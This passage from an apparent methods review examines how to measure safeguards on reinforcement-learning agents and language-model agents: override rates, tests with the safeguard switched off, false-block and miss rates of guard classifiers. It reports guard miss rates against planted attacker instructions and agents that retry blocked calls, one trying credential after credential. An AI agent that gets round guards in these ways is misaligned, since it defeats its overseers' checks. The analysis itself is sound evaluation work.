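Hamilton and colleagues also tested an "implicit" simplex safeguard, which simulates the backup controller some way ahead before accepting an action. The version in the table is "explicit", meaning it checks against a set of safe states defined in advance. With the implicit version, agents trained without a penalty averaged 137 overrides and a return of +2.0, which is too high for the spacecraft to have been speeding. The explicit version therefore probably stepped in when the spacecraft was already slightly over the limit. A separate violations column would have shown whether these minor breaches occurred.

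Much of the fall from 69% to 0.15% may be due to the speeding penalty rather than the override penalty. The reward table lists both for agents trained with penalties, and the speeding penalty is at least 100 times as large. With the implicit safeguard, which apparently prevented speeding, adding the penalties cut the override rate only from 28% to 18%. Agents that never trained with a safeguard reached 0.14% (second row of the table), which also supports this explanation.

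### Learning from corrected actions

Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the shield's action rather than the agent's. The last row of the table is a reason to be cautious about this advice, because the agents in that row never docked and the safeguard overrode them at almost every step.

In quadrotor experiments, Krasowski and colleagues found the same problem with a different safeguard, which replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one. Their PPO agents with discrete actions had an override rate of 82% after learning from the executed actions. The rate was 2% when the agents learned from their own proposed actions, and rounded to zero when each override was also penalized.

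Krasowski and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with PPO, an on-policy algorithm designed to train on actions chosen by its current policy. The corrected actions don't come from that policy. The mismatch is worse with replacement than with projection because replacement moves the action further from anything the agent would have chosen. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that can learn from actions it did not choose, had an override rate of 5% with random replacement, whichever action it learned from. The advice therefore seems reasonable for off-policy algorithms but risky for PPO. The override rate makes this problem easy to see. A violation count would miss it, because Krasowski and colleagues observed no violations with any of their safeguards.

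### How large the corrections are

An override can change an action slightly or reverse it. If a robot proposes to drive at 1.2 m/s and the safeguard permits 1.19 m/s, that counts as one override, and so does an emergency stop. Hamilton and colleagues report a "Correction" column as well as a count, which is unusual.

The two simplest kinds of safeguard in the study differ in how often and how strongly they override the agent. For agents trained with the safeguard and no penalty in the two-dimensional task, the implicit simplex safeguard overrode 28% of steps, with a mean correction of 2.19. The explicit version of the active set-invariance filter, a projection method, overrode 88% of steps, with a mean correction of 0.91. The filter intervened about three times as often, but its average correction was less than half as large, so the total correction per episode was about the same, which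 the override rate alone would not show.

Averaging the correction size over the wrong set of steps or episodes makes it much less useful. In the three-dimensional version of the task, one group of agents had a mean of 0.001 overrides per episode, which is exactly one override in 1,000 episodes. The mean correction was 0.0008, with a standard deviation of 0.0247. These figures fit a single correction of about 0.78 averaged with 999 zeros. The safeguard's only correction was substantial, but the mean makes it look negligible. In the docking table above, the mean correction is 0.06 with the penalty and 0.94 without it, and readers cannot tell how much of this difference comes from episodes with no override.

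Averaging the size of overrides over only the overridden steps keeps size separate from frequency. When there are very few overrides, listing each one's size is more informative than averaging.

The correction size also needs a unit. In the two-dimensional task, each of the two thrust components ranges from −1 to 1, so two permitted actions are at most about 2.83 apart in straight-line distance. The agents that learned from corrected actions have a mean correction of 12.8, so either they proposed thrusts far outside the permitted range or the column measures something other than straight-line distance. A paper should state whether it limits proposed actions to the permitted range before measuring corrections, and it should divide each component by its range if the components have different units.

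For many agents, there is no sensible way to measure the distance between two actions. Krasowski and colleagues note that defining one may be impossible when actions are discrete. It is hard to say, for example, how far sending an email is from refusing to send it. For guards on language-model agents, it is more practical to report how many calls the guard blocked, how many it edited, and how many it held for a person's approval.

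### What moves the rate besides the agent

The override rate depends on the safeguard as well as the agent, so it doesn't measure the agent alone. Hamilton and colleagues trained several groups of agents in the same way, with no safeguard and a penalty for speeding, and tested each group with a different safeguard. The groups were about equally safe, with around one violation per episode when no safeguard was on. In the two-dimensional task, the two simplex safeguards overrode these agents on roughly 0.1% of steps, and the two filters overrode them on 17% and 18%.

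How often a safeguard overrides an agent depends partly on when the safeguard acts. A simplex design intervenes only at the last moment, while a filter starts making small corrections before the agent reaches the safety boundary. A more cautious safeguard will usually override the same agent more often, so override rates are comparable between agents only if the safeguard and its settings are the same.

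In an extreme case, the override rate reflects nothing about the agent. In the three-dimensional task, the implicit filter overrode almost every step of every agent. Three groups trained in different ways had the same average return, episode length and success rate (2.9%) to every printed decimal place, so the agents' proposed actions evidently had no influence on where the spacecraft went. The groups' mean corrections still differed (0.96, 0.77 and 5.36) because the agents proposed different actions. When agents trained in different ways all have override rates near 100%, there is reason to inspect the safeguard before blaming the agents.

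Even an ideal shield may have to override an agent that already meets its safety requirement. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this for requirements that allow some probability of disaster. The proof uses a small example, which can be pictured as a coin toss that sends an agent to one of two rooms. Each room has one safe action and one that always ends in disaster, and the risk of disaster must be at most 50%.

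An agent that takes the disastrous action in only one of the two rooms meets the requirement exactly, whichever room it is. An agent that takes it in both has a risk of 100%. The shield has information only about the room the agent is in, not about what the agent would have done in the other one. To rule out the agent that takes the action in both rooms, the shield has to block it in at least one, which means overriding an agent that meets the requirement. The number of overrides is therefore not a count of the agent's mistakes, and whether each override was justified has to be measured separately.

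Override counts also depend on the states the agent visits. An agent that starts near a hazard or has to pass close to one gets more overrides than the same agent in open space. In the study by Hamilton and colleagues, seven of the eight groups of pendulum agents averaged fewer than 0.3 overrides per 200-step episode, including those trained without a safeguard. The eighth group, PPO agents that learned from corrected actions, averaged about 28. The near-zero rates mainly reflect an easy task, and a test in which the safeguard never acts can't show whether it works.

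The safeguard influences which states come next. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection tends to leave the system close to the edge of what is safe, where few safe actions remain for the following step. If the agent proposes several unsafe actions in a row, the set of safe actions can shrink very quickly. One override can therefore cause the next, which may be part of the reason projection had a higher override rate than replacement in their experiments. When SAC learned from its own proposed actions on the quadrotor, the override rate was 52% with projection and 5% with random replacement, although both used the same check for safe actions.

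### One name for two different measurements

A mask leaves no overrides to count in the ordinary sense. In the 2023 version of their survey, Krasowski and colleagues deal with this by defining the "intervention rate" twice:

- For replacement and projection, it is the share of steps in an episode on which the safeguard altered the action.
- For masking, it is the average volume of the safe action set over an episode, divided by its volume at the system's equilibrium point, $V_{\text{episode}}/V_{\text{equilibrium}}$. The volume is a measure of how much choice the agent has. For a single thruster, it would be the length of the range of safe thrusts.

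The paper plots the rates for replacement, projection and masking on one axis and concludes that replacement "relies significantly less on the safety mechanism than projection and masking". Only the comparison with projection is sound, since the rates for replacement and projection both count altered steps.

A higher "intervention rate" doesn't mean more intervention under every definition. One definition uses the masking ratio, which is 1 when the agent has as much choice as at equilibrium and falls towards 0 as the mask becomes more restrictive, so more choice gives a higher rate. The published results don't fit this definition. Several masked agents on the pendulum task have a rate of 0.00, which would mean that they had practically no choice of action, yet they performed as well as any others. The table probably reports one minus the ratio, which would explain these values.

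Reversing the ratio would fix its direction, but its scale would still differ from that of the replacement score. Suppose a thruster accepts values from −1 to 1, only −0.5 to 0.5 is currently safe, and an agent proposes 0.4. A replacement safeguard leaves this safe action unchanged and records no override. The continuous mask of Krasowski and colleagues rescales the full range to fit the safe one, so 0.4 becomes 0.2. If every step were like this one, and the full range were safe at equilibrium, the same agent would score 0% under replacement and 50% under masking. If they had counted altered steps for masking too, the masking score would have been close to 100%, because the mask changes almost every action whenever the safe range is narrower than the full one.

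A fairer way to compare safeguards is an allowed-action ratio, the share of available actions that the safeguard would permit, averaged over the states the agent visits. If a drone can move in four directions and the shield forbids one, the ratio in that state is 75%, whichever direction the drone chooses. The ratio works for masks and for shields that act after the agent has chosen, because one can be converted into the other. Heck and colleagues give the conversion, in which the mask allows exactly the actions that the other shield would leave unchanged.

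The ratio measures how permissive the safeguard is, which varies widely among probabilistic shields. Heck and colleagues describe an "optimistic" shield, which assumes the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on and in practice blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions. Their "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst and in practice permits the same actions as a classical shield, which blocks any action with even a tiny chance of disaster.

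Reporting the allowed-action ratio next to the override rate also gives readers a baseline for the override rate. An agent that chose actions uniformly at random in the same states would have an override rate of one minus the ratio. If a shield allows 75% of actions and overrides an agent on 2% of steps, the agent has learned to avoid most of what the shield forbids. If the override rate is 25%, the agent does no better than chance. This baseline applies only to the states in the test, since a random agent acting on its own would reach different states.

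### Why a bare count misleads

Papers sometimes report only the total number of interventions or the average per episode, which isn't enough to compare agents whose episodes differ in length. In the docking results with the explicit filter and no penalty, the filter overrode PPO agents on 88% of steps and SAC agents on 26%, although the average counts per episode were similar, at 288 and 257. The rates differ so much because PPO episodes averaged 327 steps and SAC episodes 974.

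SAC's lower override rate doesn't make it the better algorithm here, because the SAC agents docked in only 0.1% of episodes, compared with 96% for the PPO agents. The SAC episodes usually ran to the time limit of 1,000 steps, and every extra step without an override lowers the rate. With the explicit simplex safeguard and the penalty, SAC agents had an override rate of only 2.6% but still docked just once in 1,000 episodes. An agent can avoid overrides by never attempting the hard part of the task, so the override rate should be reported with the success rate.

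Krasowski and colleagues report that a lower override rate "often coincides with a higher reward", which is true of most of their results but not all. With PPO and continuous actions, agents trained with random replacement had a lower override rate than those trained with a fail-safe controller (23% against 27%) but a clearly worse reward (−0.39 against −0.27). Neither group received a penalty for overrides. The reward therefore can't be inferred from the override rate and has to be measured separately.

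Counts also depend on how a safeguard hands back control. If a backup controller takes over for five seconds on a robot that makes ten decisions a second, the log contains 50 overrides but only one takeover. Retries cause an equivalent problem with language-model agents. A blocked agent may submit the same tool call 20 times with slightly different wording, turning one bad decision into 20 overrides. A guard that ends the attempt at the first block records at most one. Counting separate takeovers or distinct blocked requests makes these designs easier to compare, provided the paper also gives the total number of steps or calls.

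## Testing the agent with the safeguard switched off

An override rate measures how often the safeguard acts, but not what would have happened if it hadn't. A robot that needs one override a day might have been about to brush against a shelf or to drive off a loading dock. Researchers can find out directly by switching the safeguard off and running the agent again. They should do this in simulation, because violations on a real robot could cause damage or injury.

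### Four combinations of training and testing

The full test needs two groups of agents, one trained with the safeguard and one trained without it. Researchers test both groups with the safeguard on and off, which gives four results.

| | Safeguard on during the test | Safeguard off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without it | What the safeguard adds to a finished agent | The ordinary agent, for comparison |
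| Trained with it | The system as its designers intend to use it | What the agent learned to do alone |

Comparing the two results in the bottom row shows whether an agent depends on the safeguard. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it needs the safeguard to behave safely and successfully, and they look for a large fall in return and success when the safeguard is switched off. Comparing the two results in the right-hand column shows whether training with the safeguard left agents better or worse on their own. The bottom row can't show this, because an agent trained without a safeguard may also do much better with one.

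Language-model agents are usually trained without guards, which developers add afterward, so only the top row applies to them. Ray's comparison of attack rates with and without a strict guard belongs in that row.

The groups must also have the same starting states, the same rules for ending an episode, and equal tuning effort. Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier safe-learning studies using the original code and found that the comparisons often favored the new method. Some studies gave the ordinary agents a wider range of starting states, or tuned only the safe method's settings. Some made the ordinary agents learn to recover from crashes that no real vehicle could recover from. After Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

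### What happened in the docking and pendulum tasks

The ablation study by Hamilton and colleagues contains all four results for each safeguard. For the implicit simplex safeguard, the table below gives the share of episodes in which PPO agents docked in the two-dimensional task.

| How the agents trained | Docked, safeguard on | Docked, safeguard off |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no penalty | 73% | 27% |
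| Safeguard, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| No safeguard, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% |
| Safeguard and penalty for overrides | 73% | 46% |

Without a penalty, agents that trained with the safeguard fell from 92% to 34% when it was switched off. Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence on a safeguard can arise only from training with it, but agents that had never trained with it also fell, from 73% to 27%. The drops are 58 and 47 percentage points, so training with the safeguard accounts for at most about 11 points of the larger one. Most of the problem is that neither group had any reason to avoid speeding.

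The effect of training with the safeguard is clearer among the agents with penalties. Those that trained without it did equally well with it on or off, while those that trained with it fell from 73% to 46% when it was switched off. The likely reason is that agents that trained with the safeguard would rarely have received the speeding penalty, because the safeguard apparently prevented speeding in the two-dimensional task. That penalty is at least 100 times the one for an override. Their 108 overrides per episode reduced their reward by only about 0.11 in total, compared with a reward of 1 for docking.

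The three-dimensional results fit this explanation. After training with the same safeguard and the penalties, agents docked in 89% of episodes with the safeguard on and 92% with it off. The safeguard seems to have allowed some speeding, because agents trained without a penalty had an average return of −33 even while it was on. Agents trained with penalties would therefore have been penalized for speeding and learned to avoid it. If this is right, a safeguard that prevents every violation in training needs a substantial penalty for overrides, because the agent has no other way to learn to avoid violations.

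Success rates alone may not show that an agent depends on its safeguard. Agents trained with the explicit simplex safeguard and no penalty docked in 85% of two-dimensional episodes with the safeguard on and 83% with it off. However, with it off, they broke the speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. Tests with the safeguard off should therefore report violations as well as success.

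The opposite mistake, overlooking dependence on the safeguard, is possible when success is near zero even with the safeguard on. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is more common with PPO than with SAC. This is fair for the pendulum task, but in two-dimensional docking, SAC agents trained with the implicit simplex safeguard and no penalty docked in under 3% of episodes with it on, so their success rate could barely fall. With it off, their return fell from 0.5 to −49, and they were speeding on 62% of steps. These agents depended heavily on the safeguard for safety, although they were bad at docking with or without it.

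In the pendulum task, an agent has to keep a pole within about one radian of upright for 200 steps, and the episode ends at the first violation. PPO agents that learned from the safeguard's corrected actions lasted all 200 steps with the safeguard on, but only 65 on average with it off. If a share $q$ of episodes ran to the end, the mean would be at least $200q$, so $q$ is at most $65/200$, or about a third. At least two thirds of the episodes therefore ended in a violation. A paper that tested these agents only with the safeguard on would have reported no violations.

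### Dependence can differ between seeds

Hamilton and colleagues found that not every agent in a dependent group was dependent on the safeguard, and that the random seed determined which ones were. A success rate of 46% with the safeguard off could come from five agents that almost always dock and five that almost never do, or from ten agents that each dock about half the time. Testing each agent would let a team find a good one to deploy in the first case, but not in the second.

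The published averages can't distinguish these cases. Hamilton and colleagues point to the larger standard deviations as evidence of differences between seeds, but for an outcome that is either success or failure, the standard deviation over all episodes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. For a rate of 34% this is 0.47, which is exactly the value in their table, and it would be 0.47 however the successes were spread among the ten agents. The standard deviation of the return also rose, from 0.4 to 15.4, but it too mixes variation between episodes with variation between agents. Their claim is plausible, and listing each agent's two success rates would have settled it. (A rare dependent agent may not turn up among ten seeds at all.)

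### Why a safe training record can produce an unsafe agent

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found the same pattern in a version of the game Snake. One set of agents earned rewards for cutting off an enemy snake, which encourages reckless play. During training, every shielded group did better than the unshielded one. The researchers then ran each final policy for 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. All the agents did about equally well with the shield, but without it, the agent trained unshielded beat all those trained with one. Some of the shielded agents had lost 100 points for every blocked action, so a large penalty does not guarantee that an agent will learn to play well without the shield.

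Another cause is a safeguard that acts too late. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, trained a simulated running robot that had to keep part of its body within a set height range. One safeguard predicted the height a single step ahead and ended the episode if it would leave a slightly narrower range. There were no violations in training, but the final agents were consistently unsafe without the safeguard. Agents trained with a safeguard that planned 16 steps ahead were consistently safe without it.

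Wagener and colleagues think the simple safeguard failed because the robot could reach states in which every available action would trigger the safeguard. The agent therefore has to learn to avoid those states, but it may have little incentive to do so. If it earns 1 point for running fast and loses half a point for the override that follows, it does best by running fast and accepting the override. The penalty in this experiment was only 0.1. When they varied the penalty, larger ones made the agents safer with the safeguard switched off but reduced their return.

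*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests removing the shield gradually. Agents were too reliant on the shield when it was switched off suddenly, so the researchers applied it with some probability at each decision and lowered that probability over time. The agent then sometimes takes a forbidden action and learns from the bad result. This method requires real violations during training, so it suits simulation, or a shield so cautious that some of the actions it forbids are merely undesirable.

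### What override counts can say about the off test

Wagener and colleagues also prove a bound on how dangerous an agent can be without its safeguard. Let $V$ be the event that an episode contains a violation. Let $I$ be the event that the agent proposes at least one action in the episode that the safeguard would override. With the safeguard off, violations happen either in episodes without any such action or in episodes with one:

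$$P_{\text{off}}(V) = P_{\text{off}}(V \text{ and not } I) + P_{\text{off}}(V \text{ and } I).$$

The last term can't be larger than $P(I)$, since at worst every episode that would trigger the safeguard ends in a violation. In the remaining episodes the safeguard would have had nothing to do, so the same episodes are at least as likely with it on. Their contribution is therefore no more than $P_{\text{on}}(V)$, which gives

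$$P_{\text{off}}(V) \le P_{\text{on}}(V) + P(I).$$

The chance of a violation without the safeguard is at most the chance of a violation with it plus $P(I)$, the chance that an episode triggers any override. $P(I)$ is the same whether the safeguard is on or off, because the two runs don't differ until the first override. Researchers can therefore estimate both terms of this bound without switching the safeguard off, which is very useful for a physical robot that has no good simulator.

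The bound works well when overrides are rare per episode. SAC pendulum agents trained with the safeguard and no penalty averaged 0.037 overrides per 200-step test episode, so at most 3.7% of those episodes had an override. The agents had no violations with the safeguard on, so the estimated bound on the share of episodes with a violation without it is also 3.7%. The results with the safeguard off are consistent with that bound. The mean episode length was 199.807 steps with a standard deviation of 6.1, which fits exactly one episode in 1,000 ending early, after seven steps.

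A low override rate per step may not give a useful bound on violations without the safeguard. The docking agents trained with the explicit simplex safeguard and penalties had an override rate of 0.15%, but their episodes averaged 710 steps, so there was about one override per episode. If overrides occurred independently at each step, about 66% of episodes would contain at least one. The bound would then allow violations in 66% of episodes without the safeguard, on top of any that occur with it. If the same number of overrides had all occurred in one episode out of every 100, the bound would have added only 1 percentage point.

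This is why a paper should report the share of episodes with any override, which Hamilton and colleagues do not. For a count with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the share of episodes with a count above zero is at least $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$. Their mean of 1.08 and standard deviation of 1.92 therefore put the share between 24% and 100%. This bound is too weak to be reassuring, but it doesn't show that the agents are dangerous, since many overrides may be unnecessary. With the safeguard off, these agents docked as often as before and exceeded the speed limit in about one step per episode.

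The bound can also reveal a fault in the safeguard or the measurements. The three-dimensional agents trained with the implicit simplex safeguard and penalties had one override in 1,000 episodes. With the safeguard off, they averaged 1.16 violations per episode, and by the formula above, at least 22% of episodes contained a violation. The safeguard almost never acted, so switching it off can't have caused these violations. They must have been about as common with it on, unless the violation counter applied a stricter speed limit than the safeguard.

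### Ablations that remove more than one thing

An ablation removes part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Removing a safeguard often removes several effects at once, because a safeguard can change the agent's actions during training, supply a penalty, and change the agent's actions again during testing.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained agents that choose both a control action and how long to wait before the next decision. Longer waits are better, provided that the system stays stable, because they save communication. The safeguard overrides risky choices with a standard controller and the shortest possible wait, and each override costs the agent 100 points. The main ablation disabled the override and the penalty together. Mean waiting times fell in all three simulated systems, averaged over three seeds:

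| System | With override and penalty | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

Haroon and colleagues conclude that the safeguard is "essential". The results support the claim that the complete package helps, but they can't show which part of it does. The ablation compares agents trained and tested with the safeguard to agents trained and tested without it, and leaves out the other two combinations. The penalty alone might have produced most of the gain.

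One tested variant comes close to a penalty-only version, replacing the override with a penalty whose size adjusts during training. Its waiting times were 21% to 52% shorter than the full method's, and its violation rate reached 35% on the planar quadrotor. This suggests that the override matters, but the penalty also changed, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the override's effect.

Results on a more complex three-dimensional quadrotor suggest the opposite. The adjustable penalty alone gave equally long waits and no violations. Removing both override and penalty left the waits about the same but roughly doubled a measure of how far the quadrotor tilted. The safeguard never acted in tests of the full method, so switching it off for those tests alone would have changed nothing. The extra tilt must therefore come from training. Either the missing override or penalty caused it, or the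 training run happened to turn out differently, since these results appear to rest on a single seed.

An ablation that separates the effects of the override and the penalty would train four groups: with both, with the override only, with the penalty only and with neither. Testing each group with the safeguard on and off gives eight results. For the penalty-only group, the safeguard has to run in the background, so that the agent is penalized for each action the safeguard would have overridden but still carries the action out. Researchers should also check whether the agent receives information from the safeguard. Haroon and colleagues' agents observe whether the safeguard intervened at the previous step, so switching it off also changes what they observe.

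### When the safeguard will always be there

Testing the agent with the safeguard off is useful even if nobody intends to remove it, because safeguards do fail. A sensor can break, the software can crash, or a model can stop matching the world. The test gives evidence of what happens then.

How much this matters depends on how often the safeguard fails. If it is out of action in a share $f$ of episodes, and these are no harder than the rest, the overall chance of a violation is

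$$(1-f)\,P_{\text{on}}(V) + f\,P_{\text{off}}(V).$$

Suppose two agents both have violations in 0.1% of episodes with the safeguard on. With it off, the first has violations in 80% of episodes and the second in 2%. If the safeguard fails in 1% of episodes, their overall rates are about 0.9% and 0.12%, and most of the first agent's risk comes from its dependence on the safeguard. If the safeguard fails in one episode in 100,000, both rates are about 0.1% and the difference in dependence hardly matters. Safeguard failures may well coincide with difficult conditions, which would make dependence worse than these figures suggest.

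An agent's dependence on the safeguard can also stay hidden until conditions change. The cart-and-pole agents of Haroon and colleagues needed overrides on only 0.04% of steps in normal tests, but on 13.9% when the mass was 30% lower than in training. Every episode still ended safely, but the agents relied on the safeguard far more. Switching it off under the original conditions would probably not have revealed this, so it is worth repeating the test with a changed mass, noisier sensors or whatever else is likely to vary in use.

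The off test should not always decide which method is best. Hamilton and colleagues rank training methods by how well the agents perform without the safeguard. That is the right criterion if the safeguard is only available during training, for example because it needs too much computing power to run on the robot, but it could lead to the wrong choice if the safeguard is permanent. In two-dimensional docking, two groups trained with the implicit simplex safeguard. The group without a penalty did better than the group with one when the safeguard was on (92% against 73%) but worse when it was off (34% against 46%). A team with a reliable permanent safeguard should choose training without the penalty, and report the 34% so that operators know what to expect if the safeguard fails.

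## Measuring wrongly blocked actions and lost task performance

A permanent safeguard prevents violations but also blocks some acceptable actions. It may halt a warehouse robot in an empty aisle or refuse to send a harmless email. The overall override rate counts these errors together with the correct blocks, so researchers have to label each proposed action as acceptable or unsafe and calculate the override rate for each group.

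### Two rates inside the override rate

Or's review of action authorization defines two rates. The unsafe-action intervention rate, or stopped share, is the share of unsafe proposals that the safeguard changes or blocks. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable proposals that it changes or blocks.

The override rate combines the two. Suppose a share $u$ of an agent's proposals is unsafe and the safeguard stops a share $s$ of those. Correct overrides then make up a share $us$ of all proposals. The remaining $1-u$ are acceptable, and the safeguard wrongly blocks a share $f$ of them, which adds $(1-u)f$:

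$$R = us + (1-u)f.$$

Very different situations can produce the same override rate, as in these two cases with 10,000 proposals each:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 100 (1%) | 600 (6%) |
| Unsafe proposals stopped | 95 (95%) | 570 (95%) |
| Unsafe proposals missed | 5 | 30 |
| Acceptable proposals blocked | 495 (5%) | 19 (0.2%) |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Share of overrides that are mistakes | 84% | 3% |

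The safeguard in case 2 is clearly more accurate, but six times as many unsafe actions get past it because its agent proposes six times as many. Neither the override rate nor the violation count is enough to judge the safeguard.

The override rate $R$ sets a lower limit on $f$, the fraction of acceptable calls that are blocked. Since $s$, the fraction of unsafe calls that are blocked, can't exceed 100%, $f$ must be at least $(R-u)/(1-u)$, where $u$ is the fraction of calls that are unsafe. If a guard blocks 78% of calls and no more than 10% of calls are unsafe, it blocks at least about 76% of the acceptable ones.

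Some papers report precision, the share of overrides that were correct, instead of the false-block rate. Precision depends heavily on the share of test cases that are unsafe. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns written laboratory safety rules into automatic checks on a robot's actions and tests them on 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios. The best version, built from rules that human experts had annotated, caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios and wrongly flagged 4 of the safe ones, for a precision of 93%. If only 1% of scenarios were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%.

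Or's formula for the stopped share counts a modified action as stopped even if the modified version is still unsafe, so Or adds a separate score for violations that remain after the intervention. The formula also leaves out "fallback" decisions, such as handing control to a backup controller, although Or lists them among the safeguard's options. A better formula would count every kind of intervention, but only when the action the agent finally carried out was acceptable. If a test contains no unsafe proposals, Or recommends reporting the stopped share as not applicable, since a zero would imply that the safeguard had failed.

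### Comparing safeguards at the same point on the trade-off curve

Many guards on language-model agents give each proposed call a risk score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more unsafe calls but also blocks more acceptable ones. Plotting the false-block rate against the miss rate ($1-s$) for every threshold gives a trade-off curve. Ray uses a classical result from statistics to show that the information available to a guard determines the lowest achievable false-block rate at each miss rate. Going below that rate requires more information, such as the conversation that led to the call.

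A paper can make a guard look safer just by choosing a stricter threshold. For example, Ray uses 60 labeled tool calls to compare Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", with a small general-purpose language model that scores risk from 0 to 100. The small model's figures are averages over 400 random splits of the data.

| Guard | Unsafe calls missed | Acceptable calls blocked |
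|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 15% | 9% |
| Small model, strict threshold | 7% | 58% |
| Small model, medium threshold | 12% | 15% |
| Small model, loose threshold | 15% | 9% |

At the strict threshold, the small model misses less than half as many violations as Llama Guard, so it would look better in a paper that reported only misses. At the loose threshold, the two guards have the same false-block and miss rates, so the 60 calls give no reason to prefer either.

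To compare two guards fairly, a researcher chooses a false-block rate that users would tolerate, tunes each guard to that rate on one set of data, and compares their misses on another. If one guard has only a single setting, the researcher can tune the other to match its false-block rate. The area under the curve, a common one-number summary, can't replace this comparison because it can hide differences at low false-block rates, where a practical guard has to operate. Ray found three models with nearly equal areas whose curves differed visibly in that range.

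The best point on the curve depends on how common unsafe actions are and how much harm each kind of error does. Anthropic's coding agent has an "auto mode" in which classifiers approve or deny actions in place of the user. According to a summary on the website gu-log (2026), the first stage of the classifier wrongly blocked 8.5% of calls in ordinary traffic and missed 6.6% of a set of real "overeager" actions. The full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 17%.

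If 1% of calls are unsafe, then for every 10,000 calls the full pipeline lets through about 10 more unsafe calls than the first stage alone, but wrongly blocks about 800 fewer acceptable ones. The full pipeline is the better choice unless missing one unsafe call does more harm than wrongly blocking about 77 acceptable ones. The estimate of 77 is very rough because the miss rates come from only 52 examples. The reported 17% miss rate would correspond to nine misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 30%.

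### Where the labels come from

All of these rates depend on who or what labels an action unsafe, a source that Or calls an "evaluation oracle" but doesn't specify. In a simulator, researchers can copy the current state, carry out the blocked action in the copy and check whether a violation follows. For language-model agents, a person or another model usually has to judge whether the action was unsafe.

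Ray's main benchmark test labeled each instruction by its origin. The 97 requests from users counted as acceptable, and the 35 planted by an attacker counted as violations. A panel of models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with these labels. Ray sensibly doesn't conclude that the labels are wrong, because although some planted instructions look harmless out of context, the models may also share blind spots.

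In the live tests, Ray had labels for episodes but not for individual calls, because the benchmark recorded only whether an attack had succeeded by the end. Marking every call in a successful attack as unsafe would have mislabeled harmless steps, so Ray reported no call-level error rates. The strict guard blocked 78% of calls, which is an override rate, and its exact false-block rate is unknown.

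When unsafe proposals are rare, even small labeling errors can badly distort the stopped share. In case 1 above, suppose the labelers get 1% of each group wrong, and their errors are unrelated to the safeguard's decisions. They correctly label 99 unsafe proposals, but they also label 99 of the 9,900 acceptable proposals as unsafe. The safeguard stops 95% of the truly unsafe proposals and 5% of the mislabeled ones, so the measured stopped share falls from 95% to 50%, while the measured false-block rate stays at 5.0%.

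In case 2, the same labeling errors reduce the measured stopped share from 95% to 82% and raise the false-block rate from 0.20% to 0.26%. The false-block rate rises because six unsafe proposals are labeled acceptable, and the safeguard stops most of them. Most of the error is easy to correct. In case 1, only 198 of the 10,000 proposals are labeled unsafe, and rechecking those by hand would restore the stopped share to about 95%.

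If the labels come from a model similar to the guard, mistakes the two share will make both the percentage of violations stopped and the false-block rate look better than they are.

Error rates also depend on the choice of test cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a test of auto mode on 253 actions, which a Claude model labeled and people verified. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Both rates are far worse than the 17% and 0.4% above, so a different threshold can't explain the gap. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, which makes it much harder than ordinary traffic. A paper needs to describe how its proposed actions were collected so that readers know which situations its error rates apply to.

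### Scoring a log or rerunning the agent

The easiest way to test a guard is to record the proposals of an unguarded agent and apply the guard to the log. This gives correct error rates for those proposals and the correct share of episodes with at least one block. It doesn't show what happens after the first block, because a blocked agent goes on to propose something else.

A small model that Ray constructed shows how large the error can be. In it, 40% of first proposals get a high risk score, and 80% of those are violations. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of those are violations. Without a guard, $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 44\%$ of episodes contain a violation. If a guard blocks every high-scoring proposal, the estimate from the log is that only the low-scoring violations remain, in 12% of episodes.

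But a blocked agent in this model makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score. After a high-scoring first proposal, 60% of these second proposals are violations. These violations add $0.4 \times 0.6 = 24\%$, so the true rate with the guard is 36%. Scoring the log predicts a 73% reduction in violations, but the real reduction is 18%.

A guard that keeps track of what it has already blocked can block fewer acceptable proposals at the same violation rate. When violations are held to 5% of episodes in this model, the best guard with a memory blocks 0.55 acceptable proposals per episode, compared with 1.14 for a fixed threshold.

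Real agents also try again after being blocked. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, one of which had a request denied seven times in a single run as it tried one credential after another. In *S³*, Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026) tested a guard that removes the source of a risk and lets the agent continue. In tasks where a hidden trigger made the agent plan something hazardous, the guard had to start a recovery 7.8 times per task. Adding guidance that discouraged the agent from repeating the hazardous behavior cut this to 1.0. No one could have predicted that effect from a log of the unguarded agent.

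Live reruns give noisier results than a log. Ray ran the unguarded agent twice on the same 389 tasks, with settings chosen to limit randomness, and attacks succeeded 45 times in the first run and 38 in the second. With the strict guard, the counts were 4 and 9. Running the unguarded agent twice is a useful control because it measures how many outcomes change without any change to the guard.

### How many tasks the safeguard costs

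Even a low false-block rate adds up over a long task. If a task takes 20 acceptable calls and errors are independent, it will finish uninterrupted only 36% of the time under a guard with a 5% false-block rate. At a 0.4% rate, it will finish uninterrupted 92% of the time.

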